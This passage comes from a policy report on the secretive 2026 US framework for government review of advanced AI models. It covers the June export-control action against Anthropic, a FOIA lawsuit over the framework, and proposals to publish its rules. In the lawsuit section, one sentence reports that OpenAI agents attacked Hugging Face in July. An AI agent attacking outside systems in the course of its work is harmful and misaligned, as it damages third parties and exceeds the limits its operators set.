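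But the disclaimer applies only to Section 3, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have by law, including export controls. A third clause prevents anyone from using the order to claim a right in court, so a developer who felt forced to take part could not sue based on the disclaimer alone.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies several possible weaknesses in the framework. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The government would collect sensitive details about models in one place, which could attract hackers. Because the classified tests measure only cyber capabilities, they would miss a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was bad at hacking.

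### Two interventions before the framework existed

The government took its best-known actions against AI models in 2026 without this framework, which the agencies hadn't finished. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive about its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and suspended access to both worldwide. According to the *Complaint* (2026) by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued for the records, the department relied on an export-control power that nobody had used before to control access to an AI model.

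The government first let a limited group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, without naming them or explaining how it had chosen them. The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

OpenAI's case was less formal. On June 26, the company confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted. RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, reported that OpenAI acted under pressure from the administration and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". A source quoted in Mowshowitz's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* said the administration wanted to be sure companies with such powerful models had adequate safeguards.

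| Action | Date | Developer's choice | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control directive | June 12 | None | Anthropic suspended two models worldwide |
| Informal request to OpenAI | Late June | Formally free to refuse | GPT-5.6 went first to vetted organizations |
| Framework under the order | Dated July 31 | Formally free to refuse | Government access for up to 30 days before partners get the model |

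Commentators quickly concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued this in June, as did Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). After the government completed the framework, the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called it "voluntary" in name only.

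The description fits the events of June well. Whether it fits the framework depends on what happens to a developer who declines to take part, which the government has not made public. But every developer saw Anthropic lose its best models in an hour and a half, and the Commerce Department still has the power it used then. Even without a written threat, a company can infer that refusing a voluntary review could hurt its business.

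### What leaked in August

On August 3, a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but declined to describe it. According to Protect Democracy, the official said that the fact that such documents were unclassified didn't mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". The next day, the White House went over the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details.

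People briefed on those meetings soon described some of the framework to reporters. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they said it covers models that are closed (outsiders can't download them), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. Several officials from across the administration, rather than a single agency, would review the model. During the 30 days, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it.

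The limits on employees count in the framework's favor because they address METR's warning about dangers inside the company. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that earlier proposals had overlooked internal use.

The vague definitions are harder to defend. If the framework doesn't define "state-of-the-art", a developer who has read all seven pages still can't predict whether its next model is covered. Publishing the framework would reveal this vagueness, but officials could still treat two similar models differently without breaking any rule.

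Excluding open models also means the government has no chance under the framework to examine them before anyone in the world can download them. The exclusion covers the Chinese open models that, Nolan reports, worry Washington most. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on August 5 that the administration was considering adding open models. Some smaller developers fear that if only closed models can go through the review, customers may come to prefer them as "government-approved".

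It is also unclear whether allied governments can be trusted partners. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all. Under the order, the US government gets a covered model before its "other trusted partners". If the UK's AI Security Institute counted as one of these, it would get the model after the US government. Anthropic left the institute out of its tests of Mythos 5.1 in September, but no published evidence connects that decision to the framework.

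### The testing center at NIST

The government already had a civilian body for testing AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It belongs to NIST, the standards agency that also runs the face recognition tests. CAISI is separate from CISA, the cybersecurity agency that helped design the framework.

NIST had earlier agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to get access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements didn't require public transparency about the tests or cover every leading developer. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported in May that CAISI had voluntary testing agreements with five developers, separate from the planned executive order. So secrecy in US government testing predates the order, and the order did not have to build on CAISI's work.

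NIST has a small part in the new system. The order directs the three lead agencies to consult NIST's director about Section 3 in general, but leaves NIST off the list of officials whom the NSA's director should consult about the threshold. CAISI can keep testing models under its own agreements, but the order gives it no guaranteed role in deciding which models the government treats as dangerous.

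Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". CISA, the main civilian agency chosen for this work, may lack the capacity to do it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reported in June that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The NSA can probably hire and keep people who understand hacking, which is a good reason to give it the tests but a weaker reason to let it write the rules on who gets access to the models.

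### The lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the records under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal documents unless an exemption applies. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) covered the framework's full text, legal basis and participating companies. The request also covered the companies, terms and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a program started in July in which government and industry share information about software flaws.

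The nonprofit sued on September 1. It did not ask for the classified tests or the threshold. It wanted the rules around them, which it believed were unclassified, and it gave four reasons why keeping them secret prevents accountability:

- Congress can't oversee a program whose terms it hasn't seen.
- Courts can't review a decision if they don't know what it was.
- Companies outside the program can't find out why they were left out.
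- The public can't tell whether the government decided on the merits or did someone a favor.

Protect Democracy also pointed to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI and METR published detailed reports within about six weeks, so other researchers could start working on the problem. Nobody outside the framework can tell whether the government's review tests for the same kind of failure.

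The first documents arrived in mid-September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes 132 pages on which the government had blacked out almost everything. The little that remained included the names of two officials. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September.

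On October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, but it had to list them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the list, which is the most detailed official description of the framework so far.

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; protection of internal advice |
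| Draft of an executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | Protection of internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

On June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, the government was already telling developers which partners could have early access. Officials seem to have started with case-by-case decisions and written the rules afterward. The government also cited the draft order as the record of the program's legal basis, so its legal reasoning on file is older than the program.

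The refusal came 12 weeks after the request, enough time for nearly three 30-day reviews. By then, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. Protect Democracy got its answer relatively quickly. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, a simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average. Even a successful request will usually come too late to affect a particular model's release, though it could still improve the rules for later models.

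### The government's reasons

The government has given its reasons mostly as legal exemptions. In its October letter, it argues that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It adds that officials compiled the lists of trusted partners from confidential customer lists, which developers had submitted for national security purposes. Its remaining arguments are that presidents need private advice and that agencies need to discuss policy and consult lawyers in confidence.

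These reasons are strongest for the partner lists. A hacker who couldn't get into Anthropic or OpenAI might try a small utility company that had early access to the same model, and a published list would show where to look. Developers also have an ordinary commercial reason to keep their customers' names from competitors. The classified tests should be protected too, like any hacking test that could help attackers.

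The case for hiding the framework itself is weaker. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, yet in August a White House official described the framework as unclassified. The government may have classified it later, or the official may have been careless. The letter also claims that the government can't separate out and release any harmless passage. That is hard to believe of the parts that leaked, such as the requirement to log who uses a model.

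The exemption for internal advice also fits the framework poorly. It exists mainly to let officials speak frankly before a decision, and this document appears to contain the decision. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of early November. A judge can read the withheld pages in private before ruling, which would let at least one person outside the administration compare the government's reasons for withholding them with the text.

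Another possible reason for secrecy is that developers could exploit published rules, for example by making a model open to escape review. But the companies best able to do this have already seen the framework, so secrecy can't stop them and only keeps outsiders from noticing.

### What critics would change

The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, argues that a secret review fails at its main purpose, which is to give people an independent opinion on a model so that they don't have to rely on the developer's word. If nobody knows the evaluators, their criteria or their results, the public has to take the government's word as well. Secrecy also means that an approval may look like a reward for political loyalty and a refusal like a punishment. Cato accepts that the government should withhold details that could help attackers, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered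 model or the criteria for judging one.

More than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework, according to Semafor. In their letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the two groups that led the effort, they welcomed the administration's work on AI safety and objected only to the secrecy. Supporters and opponents of strict rules can agree on this because neither side can tell how strict the framework is.

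Mingyan (Iris) Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) focuses on the NSA. In Liu's reading of the order, its director both sets the threshold and decides which models have reached it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch mistakes. Liu proposes two changes.

The first is to bring in assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already have secure facilities and experience in cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu concedes that another step would take time and money but considers this manageable.

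Liu's second proposal is for NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners. The criteria would be based on what an organization does. A water utility that was refused access could then check whether it qualified and point to the rule if it did.

The research centers would make errors less likely, but they would solve only part of the problem. They are independent of developers, unlike most AI testers, but the Defense Department pays for them and the NSA belongs to that department, so they might hesitate to tell an important client that its threshold was wrong. Their reports would probably be classified too, so the public would learn little more than it does now. Published criteria for partners would cost less and would help outsiders immediately.

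Neither change would address what happened in June. If the Commerce Department can still withdraw a model in 90 minutes, even a well-designed voluntary review offers developers little protection. A rule that limited when the department could use export controls to withdraw a model, and required it to publish its reasons afterward, would protect them more.

### What the government could publish

Most of the framework could probably be public without revealing a single test question. The table goes through the parts that matter most.

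| Part | Publish? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and answer keys | No | They could help attackers, and developers could train on them |
| Threshold for a covered model | In words, but not as a score | Developers could aim just below a known score |
| Meaning of "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" | Yes | Definitions don't reveal the tasks |
| Steps, deadlines and any way to appeal | Yes | Companies need them to plan a release |
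| Legal basis | Yes | Courts and Congress can't check it otherwise |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Yes | Applicants could see whether they qualify |
| Names of trusted partners | Only totals | Attackers might target them |
| Results and reasons for each model | In summary, once the developer has fixed urgent flaws | Users could judge the decision without learning how to repeat an attack |

The NSA could describe its threshold in words, as OpenAI does for its own thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. The government could also report each year how many AI models it reviewed, how long each review took and how many developers delayed a release as a result. The committee that reviews foreign takeovers of American companies for security risks already publishes how many cases it handled each year and how they ended, while keeping individual cases confidential.

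Some checks don't require publication. Protect Democracy worries that companies' political donations could influence who gets favorable treatment, though it has presented no proof that this has happened. An inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within, could use the secret lists to check. In an invented example, developers propose 40 customers as trusted partners, half of whom have donated to the president's causes. The government approves 18 of the 20 donors but only 11 of the 20 others. If donations made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. The inspector general would have good reason to look at individual decisions, and could publish the totals without naming anyone.

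The group that applies a secret standard can therefore be held to account if someone outside it has the right to see the standard, the skill to judge it and permission to report what they find. The framework has no publicly known check of this kind, but Congress or the administration could create one.

### Secret rules and secret questions

The US case provides little evidence about whether confidential testing works. The government has published no results, so outsiders can't tell whether its tests find dangers that developers miss. The tests may be excellent, given what the NSA knows about cyberattacks.

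The US case also combines several features that other countries could separate. The rules are secret, intelligence officials have a leading role, participation is voluntary in name, and the Commerce Department had used a far harsher power a few weeks earlier. Secrecy about the tests may therefore have little to do with any resentment among developers or distrust among the public. A government could keep every test question confidential and still publish the rules, name the agency in charge and let developers appeal.

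Almost all the critics' objections are to the secret rules. Protect Democracy expressly left the classified tests out of its lawsuit, and Cato wants targeted restrictions on dangerous details. Publishing the seven-page framework would meet many of their demands, and the NSA could keep using the same test questions.
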